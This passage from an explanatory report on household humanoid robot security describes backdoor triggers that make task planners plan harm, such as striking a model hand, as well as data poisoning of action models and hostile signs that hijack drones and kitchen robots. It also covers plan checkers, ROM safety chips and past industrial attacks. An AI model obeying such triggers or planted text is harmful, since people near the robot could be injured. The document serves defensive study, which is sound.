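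One model can also hold many triggers. With 20 in GPT2-Large, the least reliable scored 98.1%, and other words set off the harmful plan in 1.6% of tests. In another experiment, two triggers each led to a different harmful plan, and both scored 99.1%.

For the physical demonstration, the team used a robot arm on a wheeled Segway base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand on a table. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and struck the hand. The robot had one arm and no legs, although Koetsier (2026) presents this as a humanoid story in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*.

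Al Nahian and colleagues write that the demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal". It shows that a real robot will carry out such a plan if nothing checks it, but not how often a robot could injure a person, who, unlike the target in the demonstration, would not lie still on a table. The paper also gives no count of physical trials.

### Why secure boot and disconnection don't remove a backdoor

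Secure boot would accept a model with a hidden trigger, because it checks who signed the file and not how the model behaves. If a maker unknowingly trains the model on poisoned examples and then signs it, the signature is genuine and the model passes the check.

Signing models is still worthwhile because it stops an intruder from swapping in another model after the maker has tested the first one. If someone later discovers a backdoor in a model, the maker can also use the file's fingerprint to find every robot that has that model.

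Disconnecting the robot from the network doesn't help if the planner runs on board, because the microphone can still pick up a trigger word. In MuTRAP, the large model runs on a server, so disconnecting the robot would prevent it from making the harmful plan but also from planning any chores.

### Backdoors in models that control movement

Unlike a task planner, a vision-language-action model outputs the robot's movements directly. An attacker can make it fail fairly easily, but making it complete a task the attacker has chosen is much harder, because the robot has to keep adjusting as its arm and the objects move.

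*AttackVLA* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a robot perform a long sequence of movements the attacker chose. The researchers tried it in simulation and on physical robots. They argue that a backdoor works better for this than misleading the model once it is in use, because training can teach the model an action it could not previously perform.

The attacker may need to corrupt only a small share of the training data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data and tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks. Their attack outperformed every earlier one they compared it with. In a collection of 10,000 recorded demonstrations, 1% is 100 recordings, which one contractor could supply.

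A robot maker may also inherit a backdoor from the company that trained its base model. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes backdoors designed to persist through later fine-tuning on clean data.

### How a household could end up with a poisoned model

A household buyer has no control over any of this training and usually no way to find out who did it. Rakin points out that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party with the right expertise or computers. A humanoid's model might combine a base model from one company, demonstrations from several contractors and fine-tuning by another firm. A dishonest employee at any of them could have enough access to plant a hidden trigger.

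A backdoor is a poor choice for a burglar or a violent former partner. They would have to influence the AI model's training long before the attack and hope that the household bought that particular robot. Stealing the owner's password or using a Bluetooth flaw would be much easier.

The attack makes more sense for a supplier, a criminal group that has broken into one, or a government that can pressure one. One poisoned model could end up in every robot of the same type. The attacker would still have to deliver the trigger, but wouldn't necessarily have to visit each home. If the robots responded to speech from a television, one broadcast could set off many at once.

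No test described here poisoned the model of a household humanoid on sale. MuTRAP tested only small planners, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, and left out proprietary models because the team had no access to them. For a buyer today, a poisoned model is therefore a less likely danger than the flaws researchers have already found in robots on sale, but it would be much harder to notice.

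### Checking the data and testing the model

Makers can make poisoning harder by recording who supplied each training example and who ran each stage of training. These records won't reveal a backdoor, but if someone finds one, the maker can identify the supplier, remove its examples and train again. Repairing a MuTRAP backdoor could take fairly little work because the large model is clean. The maker could discard the small set of added numbers and produce new ones from trusted data.

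Reading through the training examples may not be enough to find a hidden trigger. Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* describes ProAttack, an attack that succeeded almost every time in several tests of models that sort text into categories. The attackers did not mislabel any examples or insert odd trigger words, two signs a reviewer would normally look for. Sorting text is much simpler than controlling a robot, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to rely on inspection alone.

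Ordinary testing has a similar weakness. A maker can run a planner through thousands of chores without ever using the trigger, and can't try every possible word and picture. Specialised scanners look for an unusually strong link between one input and one harmful output. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that multiple triggers weaken this signal, but they ran no scanner on their models. They also discuss several other defences but leave them all for later work, so MuTRAP is evidence that the attack works, not that existing defences fail.

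### Written signs that act as commands

An attacker can still mislead a model trained on clean data once the robot is in use. Words are enough, whether spoken, as in the takeover reported from GEEKCon, or written where the robot's camera can see them.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, showed misleading signs to AI models that control drones and vehicles. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls *CHAI* the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems that act in the physical world. The highest success rates were 95.5% in a task where a drone tracks an object, 81.8% in a driving task and 72.8% in a simulated emergency landing. On a real robotic vehicle, the signs worked in at least 87% of attempts in the best case.

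The attackers never touched the vehicle or entered its computer. Plain signs often failed, so the researchers used software to search for better ones. They assumed an attacker could test signs on the model beforehand and knew the standing instructions its operator had given it.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a kitchen where one language model planned the actions of household robots. They inserted hostile text into the room description given to the model, as if a camera had read a printed notice. The harmful goals included smashing a mug and shutting a knife in a microwave. The text could make the robots take harmful actions and leave their chores unfinished. The researchers treat their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some notices.

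Text aimed at one robot could also affect the others, because the planner handled them all in a single request to the model. Giving each robot its own request made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

### A second program that checks each plan

A separate checker can review a plan before the robot carries it out. It checks only what the robot is about to do, so it doesn't have to find the backdoor or recognise the sign.

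*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, which works in two stages. First, a language model receives general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the places and objects around the robot. It turns these into specific restrictions, such as a ban on driving to where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's request, so a hostile request can't influence it directly. Second, a conventional algorithm compares the robot's plan with the restrictions and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

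The team tested RoboGuard against *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get round a model's safety training. In simulation, the most effective jailbreak produced unsafe plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's workings raised the 2.3% to 5.2%. With RoboGuard, the robot could still do all ten safe tasks in the test.

In a test on a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests. That is encouraging, but a checker that misses 8% of attacks would still stop all 35 about one time in twenty.

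The algorithm reliably enforces the restrictions it receives, so the failures came from restrictions that the language model left out or got wrong. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. If the robot's cameras miss a child, the child won't be on the map, and RoboGuard can't use the child's position to keep the robot away.

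Ravichandran and colleagues did not test RoboGuard against backdoors, but it should catch some of them, since a plan to cut a hand breaks its rule against harm whatever caused the plan. The maker would need to get RoboGuard's model from a different source than the robot's own model, or the same poisoned training could affect both.

The Binghamton team built its own checker, PROTEA. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, took 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into them to create test cases. Six language models then judged the plans. When each model read a whole plan at once, the results were:

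| Model used as the judge | Harmful plans caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.7% | 92.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.2% | 91.4% |
| Phi-4 | 50.7% | 90.3% |

PROTEA checks one step at a time and keeps a record of what has happened to each object, which helps when the harmful steps are far apart. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* gives the example of a robot that puts someone's medication in a cardboard box and then throws the box away.

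The step-by-step method caught more harmful plans with the three weakest judges, but brought almost no gain and many more false alarms with the three strongest. With this method, only 68.9% of Grok-3-mini's alarms were correct, and the stronger judges flagged harmless actions such as walking towards a bin.

False alarms would matter more in a home than in the test, because nearly all household plans are harmless. If half the test plans were harmful, GPT-4o-mini's figures in the table mean that it wrongly stopped about 10% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about two plans a day in a home that asks for 20 chores. If one plan in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real, and owners would soon ignore the alarms.

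Shiqi Zhang, a member of the team, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". The test covers six categories of harm: fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, lost belongings and poisoning. It doesn't include a direct attack on a person, which is the harm the team showed in its own demonstration. The harmful plans in the test also came from editing ordinary ones, not from a planner with a backdoor.

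Both checkers need a readable plan, which a vision-language-action model may not produce if it sends movements straight to the locomotion computer. The movement alone may not reveal the danger. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that a robot tilts a kettle the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Motor-level limits could weaken a blow from the robot's arm, but they would not stop the robot from pouring the water on the child.

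## Behavioural limits in memory that cannot be rewritten remotely

A program that checks a robot's plans protects people only while it is running, and an intruder with root access could switch it off. In a 2022 interview about Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, the company's head, Elon Musk, proposed putting a safety rule where no remote intruder could change it. He was speaking to Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, on 6 April, according to Video Highlight's *A future worth getting excited about*.

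Musk said that one important safety feature would be a "localized ROM chip on the robot" that nobody could change through an over-the-air update, according to an unofficial transcript, muskwords' *A future worth getting excited about*. If anyone said "stop, stop", the robot would stop. He was worried about the AI taking over the robot and murdering people in their sleep, not about hackers, but a chip that stops the robot whoever is controlling it could help against both.

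Musk's wording allows two designs. He asked for ROM, but his description of the stop function as "not updatable remotely" would also fit rewritable memory that someone can change only with physical access to the robot.

### What Tesla has announced

In the transcript, Musk only calls the chip important, although Quartz reported that he was already implementing it. Tesla does not appear to have announced such a chip since. It may still have one, because makers rarely publish details of their safety electronics.

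The computer in the 2022 Optimus prototype supported Wi-Fi and 4G, according to 42how. In *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, Touretzky (2022) wrote that Optimus used the same software as Tesla's cars for tasks such as detecting obstacles and planning a path. An intruder with root access could presumably switch off obstacle detection, so it isn't the kind of protection Musk had described.

Musk later promised several ways to switch Optimus off. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot’s AI progress* lists a remote control, the owner's phone and a red button behind the robot's neck, and reports his assurance that Tesla would not override them. That assurance covers Tesla's behaviour, not an intruder's. An intruder with root access can make the main computer ignore the button if pressing it only sends that computer a signal, but no software can stop the button from working if it cuts power to the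 motors directly.

Tesla's Optimus robot is not yet on sale. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that early production has begun and that Tesla expects to supply outside companies around the end of 2027, starting with industrial jobs. Tesla also plans to put its new AI5 chip in the robot around April 2027. AI5 runs AI software, so it would be among the parts that a safety chip has to restrain.

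Musk said in October 2026 that Optimus still needed design changes to make it "safe and reliable", according to Baller Alert's *Tesla Optimus Robots Enter Production as Safety Fears Grow*. A separate safety chip needs its own wiring and sensors, so Tesla could add one far more cheaply before it sells the robots than after.

### Storing a limit and enforcing it

Suppose a maker stores a maximum shoulder torque of 25 newton metres in ROM, and the locomotion computer reads that number whenever it starts. An intruder with root access can't change the number, but can change the program that reads it so that the program ignores the limit and commands 60 newton metres from the motor.

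The chip can enforce the limit only if it sits between the locomotion computer and the motors, so that every movement command passes through it and no maintenance port or spare cable bypasses it. The connection from the locomotion computer should carry only movement requests, because if it also carried new settings or software, an intruder could use it to reprogram the chip.

The chip also needs its own sensors. If it got the arm's speed from the locomotion computer, an intruder who controlled that computer could report that a swinging arm was still.

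For a shoulder, the chip's program could be as short as this:

```
Repeat 1,000 times a second:
  1. Read the torque that the locomotion computer requests.
  2. Measure the joint's speed and angle with the chip's own sensors.
  3. If a reading is missing, the speed is above 1.5 radians per second,
     or the angle is outside the permitted range: stop the robot.
  4. If the request is above +25 newton metres, change it to +25.
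     If it is below -25, change it to -25.
  5. Send the result to the motor drive.
  6. Measure the current in the motor. If it implies clearly more than
     25 newton metres in either direction: stop the robot.
```

The numbers are only examples. At 1.5 radians per second, or about 86 degrees per second, a hand half a metre from the shoulder moves at 0.75 metres per second.

Engineers call the fourth step *clamping*. If the locomotion computer commands 60 newton metres, the program passes only 25 to the motor drive, and the robot can carry on with its task. If a movement is too fast, the program stops the robot instead, because capping torque does not by itself slow an arm that is already swinging.

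The last step is necessary because an intruder who had altered the motor drive's firmware could make the drive produce 60 newton metres when the chip commanded 25. The chip can detect this by measuring the current, which rises with the motor's torque. Because the drive's firmware may have been altered, the chip must also be able to cut the motor's power without relying on the drive.

Touch sensors in the hand would measure the force on a person more directly, but they may not last. Musk says in Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder* that it is hard to make flexible touch sensors that don't break after a few thousand uses. A chip that depended on such sensors would have to stop the robot whenever one failed, or let it keep moving without measuring how hard the hand was pressing.

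### A flat hand, a knife and a gas hob

A torque limit can make a robot's bare hand much less dangerous. A *newton* is roughly the weight of a 100-gram apple, and a *newton metre* is the turning force of one newton acting one metre from a joint. With a limit of 25 newton metres and an outstretched arm 0.5 metres long, the shoulder can press the hand against something with at most about 50 newtons when the arm is still:

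25 N·m ÷ 0.5 m = 50 N

This is about the weight of a five-kilogram bag of potatoes. If a flat hand spreads it over 50 square centimetres of someone's chest, the pressure is 0.01 megapascals, or 10,000 newtons per square metre. Most adults could tolerate that and push the hand away.

Now suppose that the robot is holding a kitchen knife. If 5 centimetres of its edge touch the skin and the edge is a fiftieth of a millimetre wide, the contact area is 1 square millimetre. The same force then produces a pressure 5,000 times higher:

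50 N ÷ 0.000001 m² = 50,000,000 N/m² = 50 megapascals

A sharp knife can cut skin with much less force than this. The chip would measure the same torque and speed in both cases, so it would allow both movements.

A lower torque limit doesn't solve the problem. To reduce the pressure under the blade to that of the flat hand, the maker would have to limit the force to 0.01 newtons, about the weight of one gram, which is too little to pick up a cup. Many household jobs need both considerable force and precision, a combination Musk calls one of the hardest things in robotics. His example is driving a small screw into wood.

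The 50-newton figure depends on the robot's posture. If the robot bends its arm so that its hand is 0.25 metres from the shoulder, the same torque produces 100 newtons. It can also lean on someone through a straight arm with little torque at the shoulder, and NEO weighs about 290 newtons. The chip therefore has to check several joints together, and it still can't prevent the robot from falling on someone.

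Turning on a gas hob takes even less force than using a knife. Suppose the knob takes 0.3 newton metres to turn and the limit at the robot's wrist is 3. A hijacked robot could turn on the gas without lighting it, using a tenth of the permitted torque, while moving slowly and keeping every joint within its normal range. Its movements might be identical to those it makes before cooking soup, except that it never presses the ignition button. The chip would not intervene, even if the whole family were asleep upstairs.

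### Which limits reduce to numbers

A simple chip can enforce a limit if it can measure the relevant quantity and compare it with a fixed number. Some household rules meet this condition, some meet it only partly, and the broadest don't meet it at all.

| Limit | What the chip has to know | Can a simple fixed chip enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum torque | Current in each motor | Yes |
| Maximum speed | Speed of each joint | Yes |
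| Joint range, such as keeping the hands below head height | Angle of each joint and of the body | Yes, with its own tilt sensor |
| Stay out of the nursery | The robot's position in the house | Only with a trustworthy way to find its position |
| Keep away from people | Where people are | Partly; a distance sensor can't tell a person from a cupboard |
| Never point a knife at anyone | What the robot is holding and who is nearby | No |
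| Do not harm | The scene, and what will probably happen next | No |

Storing the nursery's coordinates might not be enough to enforce the rule about that room, because robots usually work out their position from cameras and a map, using programs on the main computer. An intruder could make those programs report that the robot was in the kitchen. A magnetic strip across the nursery doorway would be harder to fake from a distance. The chip could detect the strip with its own sensor and stop the robot before it crossed, without any other information about the house.

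Keeping away from people is harder because household work brings a robot close to them. A chip that stopped all movement within 30 centimetres of any object would prevent many collisions, but the robot would also be unable to pick up a plate. The robot has to recognise plates and faces to treat them differently.

### Why "do not harm" is difficult to freeze

A general rule against harm has to cover knives, gas and countless other hazards. A short program can't list them all, so the maker would need an AI model that interprets images and predicts consequences. Such a model can take up many gigabytes, whereas the program and limits for a clamping chip might fit in a few thousand bytes.

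A maker could freeze even a model this large by storing it in flash memory and removing the electrical connection needed to write to it. But the model would need a second powerful processor and its own cameras, or at least camera signals that an intruder couldn't alter. Makers also already have reason to limit memory. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla reduced the memory in its AI5 and AI6 chips so that it could produce more of them for Optimus, and that Musk expects almost no loss of performance.

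Testing is a bigger obstacle. If the clamping chip receives the requested torque and the measured speed as 16-bit numbers, each has 65,536 possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion combinations. A computer running a million tests a second could try them all in about 72 minutes. Further inputs, such as the angle, would add work, but engineers can check the chip's simple comparisons mathematically instead of trying every value.

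Nobody can do the same for a model that looks at pictures. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. A maker can test only a tiny sample of them and will keep discovering mistakes after the robot is on sale. Freezing the model would prevent the maker from correcting them.

A frozen model would also give attackers a target that never changes. Someone could buy one robot and experiment for months with signs, camera angles and disguised objects until the model misjudged a dangerous scene. The same trick would probably work on every robot with that model for as long as people used them. Any backdoor in the model would also be permanent. A fixed torque limit of 25 newton metres is not vulnerable to visual tricks because it does not depend on what the robot's cameras see.

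The models are still changing quickly. According to Lambert, Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla was still working through problems with the architecture of Optimus's AI and planned to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to collect training data. In December Musk presented Groktimus, which combines Tesla's vision technology with the AI model Grok. *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속* (함, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Groktimus played computer games to show general control technology for Optimus, and notes that the technology still needs verification. Tesla is in no position to choose one model and keep it for ten years while it is still deciding how its robot should understand a room.

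A maker could still use a model to check for harm, as RoboGuard does, and update it as better versions become available. The maker would have to protect that model like any other software, and an intruder might get past it. The fixed chip would then continue to limit torque and speed, but it would not stop harmful actions within those limits, such as turning on the gas.

### Permanent mistakes and altered settings

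Even a simple numerical limit can be wrong. An engineer might enter a value in the wrong unit, or a limit that seemed safe for adults might turn out to be too high for toddlers. A limit can also be too low, because a robot that stumbles may need a brief burst of torque in its legs to avoid falling on the person beside it.

If a limit stored in ROM contains a mistake, someone has to replace the chip in every robot. According to Lambert, Tesla is installing a production line designed to reach about 20,000 robots a week. At that rate, a mistake that went unnoticed for six months would be in about 520,000 robots. Rewritable memory would let the maker correct them all with an update, but an intruder who could send a false update could remove the limit from them all just as quickly. Intruders have already targeted the safety settings of industrial plants.

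Some values also differ between robots. When a technician fits a new arm, the chip has to store the new sensor reading for an arm hanging straight down. A robot that helps someone out of bed may need more torque than one that folds laundry. True ROM can't hold such values unless a technician replaces the chip whenever they change.

A physical switch offers a compromise:

| Where the limit is stored | Who can change it | How someone corrects a mistake |
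|---|---|---|
| ROM | Nobody | By replacing the chip |
| Rewritable memory with remote updates | The maker, or an intruder who can imitate the maker | With an update to every connected robot |
| Rewritable memory with a physical key or switch | Someone standing at the robot | With a visit or help from the owner |

The switch should complete the electrical connection that the memory needs for writing. If it only signalled the main computer to allow writing, an intruder who controlled that computer could allow it without the switch. The chip should also keep the motors off until someone turns the switch back. A key that springs back would prevent people from accidentally leaving the memory writable.

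A technician at the robot could still approve a harmful change without realising it. A hijacked computer could show a limit of 25 newton metres on its screen and send 60 to the chip. The chip therefore needs its own small display showing the number it is about to store. The maker could also require a valid signature on every change, so that a burglar would need more than the key.

A fixed torque ceiling in ROM would reduce the damage from a bad setting. Suppose the ceiling is 40 newton metres and the normal limit is 25. A technician could raise the limit to 35 for someone who needs help getting up, but nobody could raise it above 40. The ceiling would also apply to an owner who wanted to use the robot to hurt someone else in the home. But it has to be high enough for the most demanding permitted use, so it protects people less than the normal limit does.

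The maker could allow limits to be lowered through the network but still require the key to raise them. If it learned that 25 newton metres was too much, it could then send every robot a lower limit. An intruder could misuse this only to weaken the robot. But a robot that suddenly weakens while lifting someone could drop them, so the chip should apply a lower limit only once the robot is sitting down with its hands empty.

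### Who may say "stop"

Musk's example was a spoken command, which is harder to recognise than an excessive torque. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* quotes it as "stop stop stop". A program that recognises one or two words can be small enough for a simple chip. The chip would need its own way to cut the motors' power and its own microphone, because an intruder in the main computer could switch off any microphone that computer controls.

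The chip would sometimes miss the command because the robot's motors make noise and an intruder could play loud music through its speaker. A frightened child may scream without using the right word, some people can't speak, and a sleeping person can't give the command. A button or handheld remote control would help some of these people, as long as it didn't depend on the main computer.

The chip can also raise false alarms, because "stop" is a common word. If the people and the television near a robot produced 20,000 words a day, and the chip mistook one in 100,000 for the command, the robot would stop without reason about once every five days. Requiring the word three times in a row would reduce these mistakes, but a person in danger would need longer to give the command.

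A stranger could also stop the robot on purpose. Musk wanted the robot to obey anyone who told it to stop, so a burglar could stop it from the window, and one radio broadcast could stop robots in many homes.

It makes sense for the robot to accept a stop command from anyone. If it obeyed only voices it knows, a visiting child could not stop it. A false stop usually only interrupts a chore, while ignoring a real one may leave someone injured. Restarting should be harder. If the robot stays still until someone presses a button on its body, an intruder can't stop it and then immediately set it moving again.

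Some false stops do more harm than an interrupted chore. At Tesla's diner in Los Angeles, an Optimus serving popcorn froze on opening day, and visitors heard that it had lost its connection, according to Electrek. The people waiting were in no danger, but a robot that froze while carrying boiling water or supporting an elderly person could hurt someone, and a two-legged robot may fall if its motors lose power. If a robot stops whenever it loses its connection, an attacker can make it stop by jamming the radio signal, without breaking into the robot.

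Repeated false alarms could also lead owners to disable the stop command. An attacker might cause them by playing the stop word through a hijacked toy several times a day until the family disabled the command. If the command were in ROM, the family couldn't disable it, but they could cover the microphone with tape.

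## Attacks on separate safety controllers

Industrial companies have long used safety limits and controllers like those proposed for household robots, and intruders have already attacked them. In 2017 researchers showed how to remove a robot arm's safety limits over a network. The same year, hackers reprogrammed controllers used only to shut down a Saudi refinery in an emergency.

### A robot arm with altered limits

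Universal Robots' arms work beside people without a fence, so they depend on safety settings. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* lists settings that cap force, momentum and speed, limit how the arm may point a sharp tool, and define virtual walls the arm must not cross. The company that installs an arm chooses these settings for the workplace and protects them with a password.

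The robot stored the settings in a file and calculated the file's *checksum*, a short number that normally changes when the file does. Installers commonly wrote the checksum on the hardware so that anyone could later check whether the settings had changed.

A checksum detects accidents better than attacks. Suppose the file contains a speed limit of 250, a force limit of 150 and an unused value of 100, and the checksum is their sum, 500. If a storage fault changes the speed limit to 251, the sum becomes 501 and the robot detects the error. But an attacker can raise the speed limit to 300 and lower the unused value to 50, and the sum is still 500. Real checksums use more complicated arithmetic, but an attacker who knows the formula can often do the same.

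IOActive researchers Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa combined six flaws. They couldn't change the safety settings with the ordinary network commands they tried, but a memory overflow gave them root access. They could then remove the virtual walls and disable the emergency buttons and sensors by replacing the settings file with one that had the same checksum. Another service let them move the joints without authentication, at any speed they chose.

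The demonstration ran the robot's real control program in the maker's simulator, so it showed that the program accepted the false settings, but not how all the safety electronics in a physical arm would have reacted. IOActive cites a Montreal study which found that one of the smaller arms could fracture a skull even at low speed.

Writing the checksum on the hardware was a good idea because an intruder can't alter it remotely. A cryptographic fingerprint would have worked better, since finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. But an intruder with root access could still make the screen show the old fingerprint, so a separate device has to calculate the current one.

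IOActive reported the flaws to Universal Robots in January 2017, but the company still hadn't fixed them later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*. Rethink Robotics, whose arms the researchers had also examined, had fixed its own flaws in February.

In July 2018 NCCIC, a US government cybersecurity centre, published an advisory on related flaws in newer software. The advisory, *Universal Robots Robot Controllers* (now archived by the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA), says the maker advised customers to keep the arms off networks where possible and to let only trusted people touch the controls. By April 2022 the maker had added a configurable firewall and support for encrypted connections, according to its statement in NIST's *CVE-2018-10635 Detail*. Its older models would still depend on the factory's own firewall. Neither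 document mentions the checksum, so it is unclear whether a forged settings file would still pass.

### Triton: malware in a refinery's shutdown system

The refinery had stronger protection than the robot arm, because its safety controllers were separate machines. They monitored the process for unsafe conditions and could shut equipment down automatically. Schneider Electric made them under the Triconex brand.

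According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), the hackers had entered the office network of the refinery, Petro Rabigh, by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Sanctions Evasion Networks and Russian Technology Companies Enabling Putin's War* (2022) instead says they delivered the malware through phishing. With stolen administrator logins, they reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, then installed malware now known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan.

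The controllers didn't check who was sending them a new program, as CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) explains. They had a physical key switch, and the hackers could overwrite only controllers whose key was in the "program" position, according to E&E News. Staff should have turned the key to that position only while changing a program, but at least six controllers had been left in it while the plant was running. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* adds that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against recommended practice.

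Turning the keys back afterwards would not have removed the malware, but a full reset would have, because the malware changed only working memory. CISA found that, once installed, it carried out the hackers' commands in every key position. It also altered a check that compared the firmware in working memory with the permanent copy. A behavioural limit in ROM could fail in the same way if the chip used a copy of it in rewritable memory.

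The hackers were probably discovered because of their own mistake. In early June, one controller shut down part of the plant. Schneider Electric's specialists tested it on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual, and the refinery restarted after about a week. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers started another shutdown after their redundant processors, which run the same program and compare it, failed a validation check.

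This time, investigators looked beyond the controllers, noticed unusual communication between the office network and the plant's workstations, and then found the Triton files. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000 over ten days and reports no physical damage.

The check between processors protects against faults, and it worked because the malware was faulty. Better malware might have stayed hidden until the hackers wanted to use it. CISA thinks the hackers probably planned to attack the refinery's ordinary controls at the same time, so that the process would become dangerous and nothing would shut it down. An investigator told E&E News that the worst outcome could have been an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide gas.

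The security company FireEye publicly linked the attack to a Moscow research institute, TsNIIKhM, in October 2018. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute two years later. In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says he and others also tried and failed to hack a US company that owned similar refineries. Prosecutors would have to prove these allegations in court. On 31 March the Treasury sanctioned Gladkikh, the institute's director Sergei Bobkov and his deputy Konstantin Malevanyy.

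### Five conditions for an independent safety controller

Both attacks got past protections that would have worked against ordinary accidents. A humanoid's safety controller would need to meet at least five conditions to resist an intruder who has root access to the main computer.

| Condition | What happened without it in 2017 | How a humanoid could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | Root access to the robot arm's computer was enough to change its limits | A second processor with its own memory, sensors and way to cut motor power |
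| No write path from the main computer | An infected workstation could reprogram the refinery's controllers | A connection that carries movement requests but never settings or software |
| Authenticated changes | The refinery's controllers accepted programs from any sender | A valid signature on every change, made with a key stored outside the robot |
| A physical switch | The refinery had switches, but the keys were in the wrong position | A switch that electrically blocks writing and keeps the motors off while it is open to changes |
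| An alarm when settings differ from a reference | The arm's forged file had the right checksum, and Triton altered the controller's own check | A separate device that compares the settings with a protected copy |

Signature checks would not have stopped the Triton malware if the signing key was on the workstation it infected. Later Triconex models check signatures, but CISA warns that an intruder could sign malware with the key stored on the programming computer. To prevent this, a robot maker would have to keep the key off technicians' laptops and give technicians only changes it has already signed, each for a single robot.

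Triton could operate whatever the key's position, which suggests that software in the controller determined what each position allowed. Once the hackers had changed that software, the position no longer mattered. Malware can't bypass a switch that physically disconnects the memory's write circuit, as long as the switch protects both the controller's program and its limits.

Staff still have to use the switch correctly. After the attack, Schneider Electric told customers to remove the key and lock it away, according to Automation World. Wylie and Wightman, of the security company Dragos, also advise plants to detect every program sent to a safety controller. Doing so could have alerted Petro Rabigh's engineers to the intrusion before the August shutdown.

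An alarm is harder to act on in a home, where nobody is trained to investigate it. Even specialists who had the refinery's controller in their laboratory mistook an attack for a malfunction, so an owner whose robot stops for no obvious reason will probably restart it. The safety controller could instead keep the motors off and show which setting had changed, with the old and new values. If the shoulder's torque limit had risen from 25 to 60 newton metres and no technician had visited, the owner would have a reason to call the maker.

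### Keeping a machine safe when its main software is compromised

Researchers have worked for years on controllers that let an untrusted program run a machine but take over before the machine does damage. The best-known design, *Simplex*, has three parts: a complex controller that does the work, a simple safety controller, and a decision module that chooses which of the two commands the machine.

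The decision module can't wait until the complex controller has broken a rule. Suppose that a robot's hand must not cross a line, and that it is moving towards the line at 0.75 metres per second. If the safety controller can slow it by 3 metres per second every second, the hand needs this distance to stop:

0.75² ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 0.094 metres

The decision module therefore has to hand over control while the hand is still more than 9.4 centimetres from the line. If the handover takes a hundredth of a second, the hand travels another 0.75 centimetres, so the margin has to be about 10 centimetres.

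*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives a general version of this calculation. An *admissible* state is one that breaks no safety rule, and a *recoverable* state is one from which the safety controller can keep the machine within the rules from then on. Engineers describe the machine's positions and speeds with a list of numbers, *x*, and approximate its motion with a linear equation:

ẋ = A*x* + B*u*

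Here ẋ is how fast the state changes, *u* is the command to the motors, and A and B are tables of numbers that describe the machine. They then choose another table, P, so that *x*ᵀP*x* is zero when the machine is at rest in its safe position and grows as it moves away or speeds up. The states for which *x*ᵀP*x* is below a chosen value form an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) inside the set of recoverable states. When the machine's state nears the edge of the ellipsoid, the decision module switches to the safety controller, which brings *x*ᵀP*x* back towards zero.

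The guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. Early versions of Simplex ran all three parts as programs on one computer, so an operating system crash or an intruder with root access could stop the safety controller. Later designs moved the safety controller and the decision module to a separate chip.

*S3A* (2012) used this arrangement to defend against attacks. The decision module monitored both the physical machine and the timing of the program on the main computer. A control program that repeats the same work takes a predictable amount of time, and added malicious code changes that time. In tests on an inverted pendulum, a rod kept upright by a moving cart, the system detected an intrusion within 0.6 microseconds. A typical fast control loop makes 1,000 checks a second, so this is less than a thousandth of the time between two checks. The safety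 controller was also designed to protect the pendulum from an intruder with administrator rights.

A humanoid would be much harder to protect. The timing check works because the pendulum's program is short and regular, while a robot's main computer runs an AI model, a map and many other programs whose timing varies. S3A also assumed that trusted engineers would install every update in person. That assumption fails for household robots that receive over-the-air updates, unless the safety controller's software is never updated that way.

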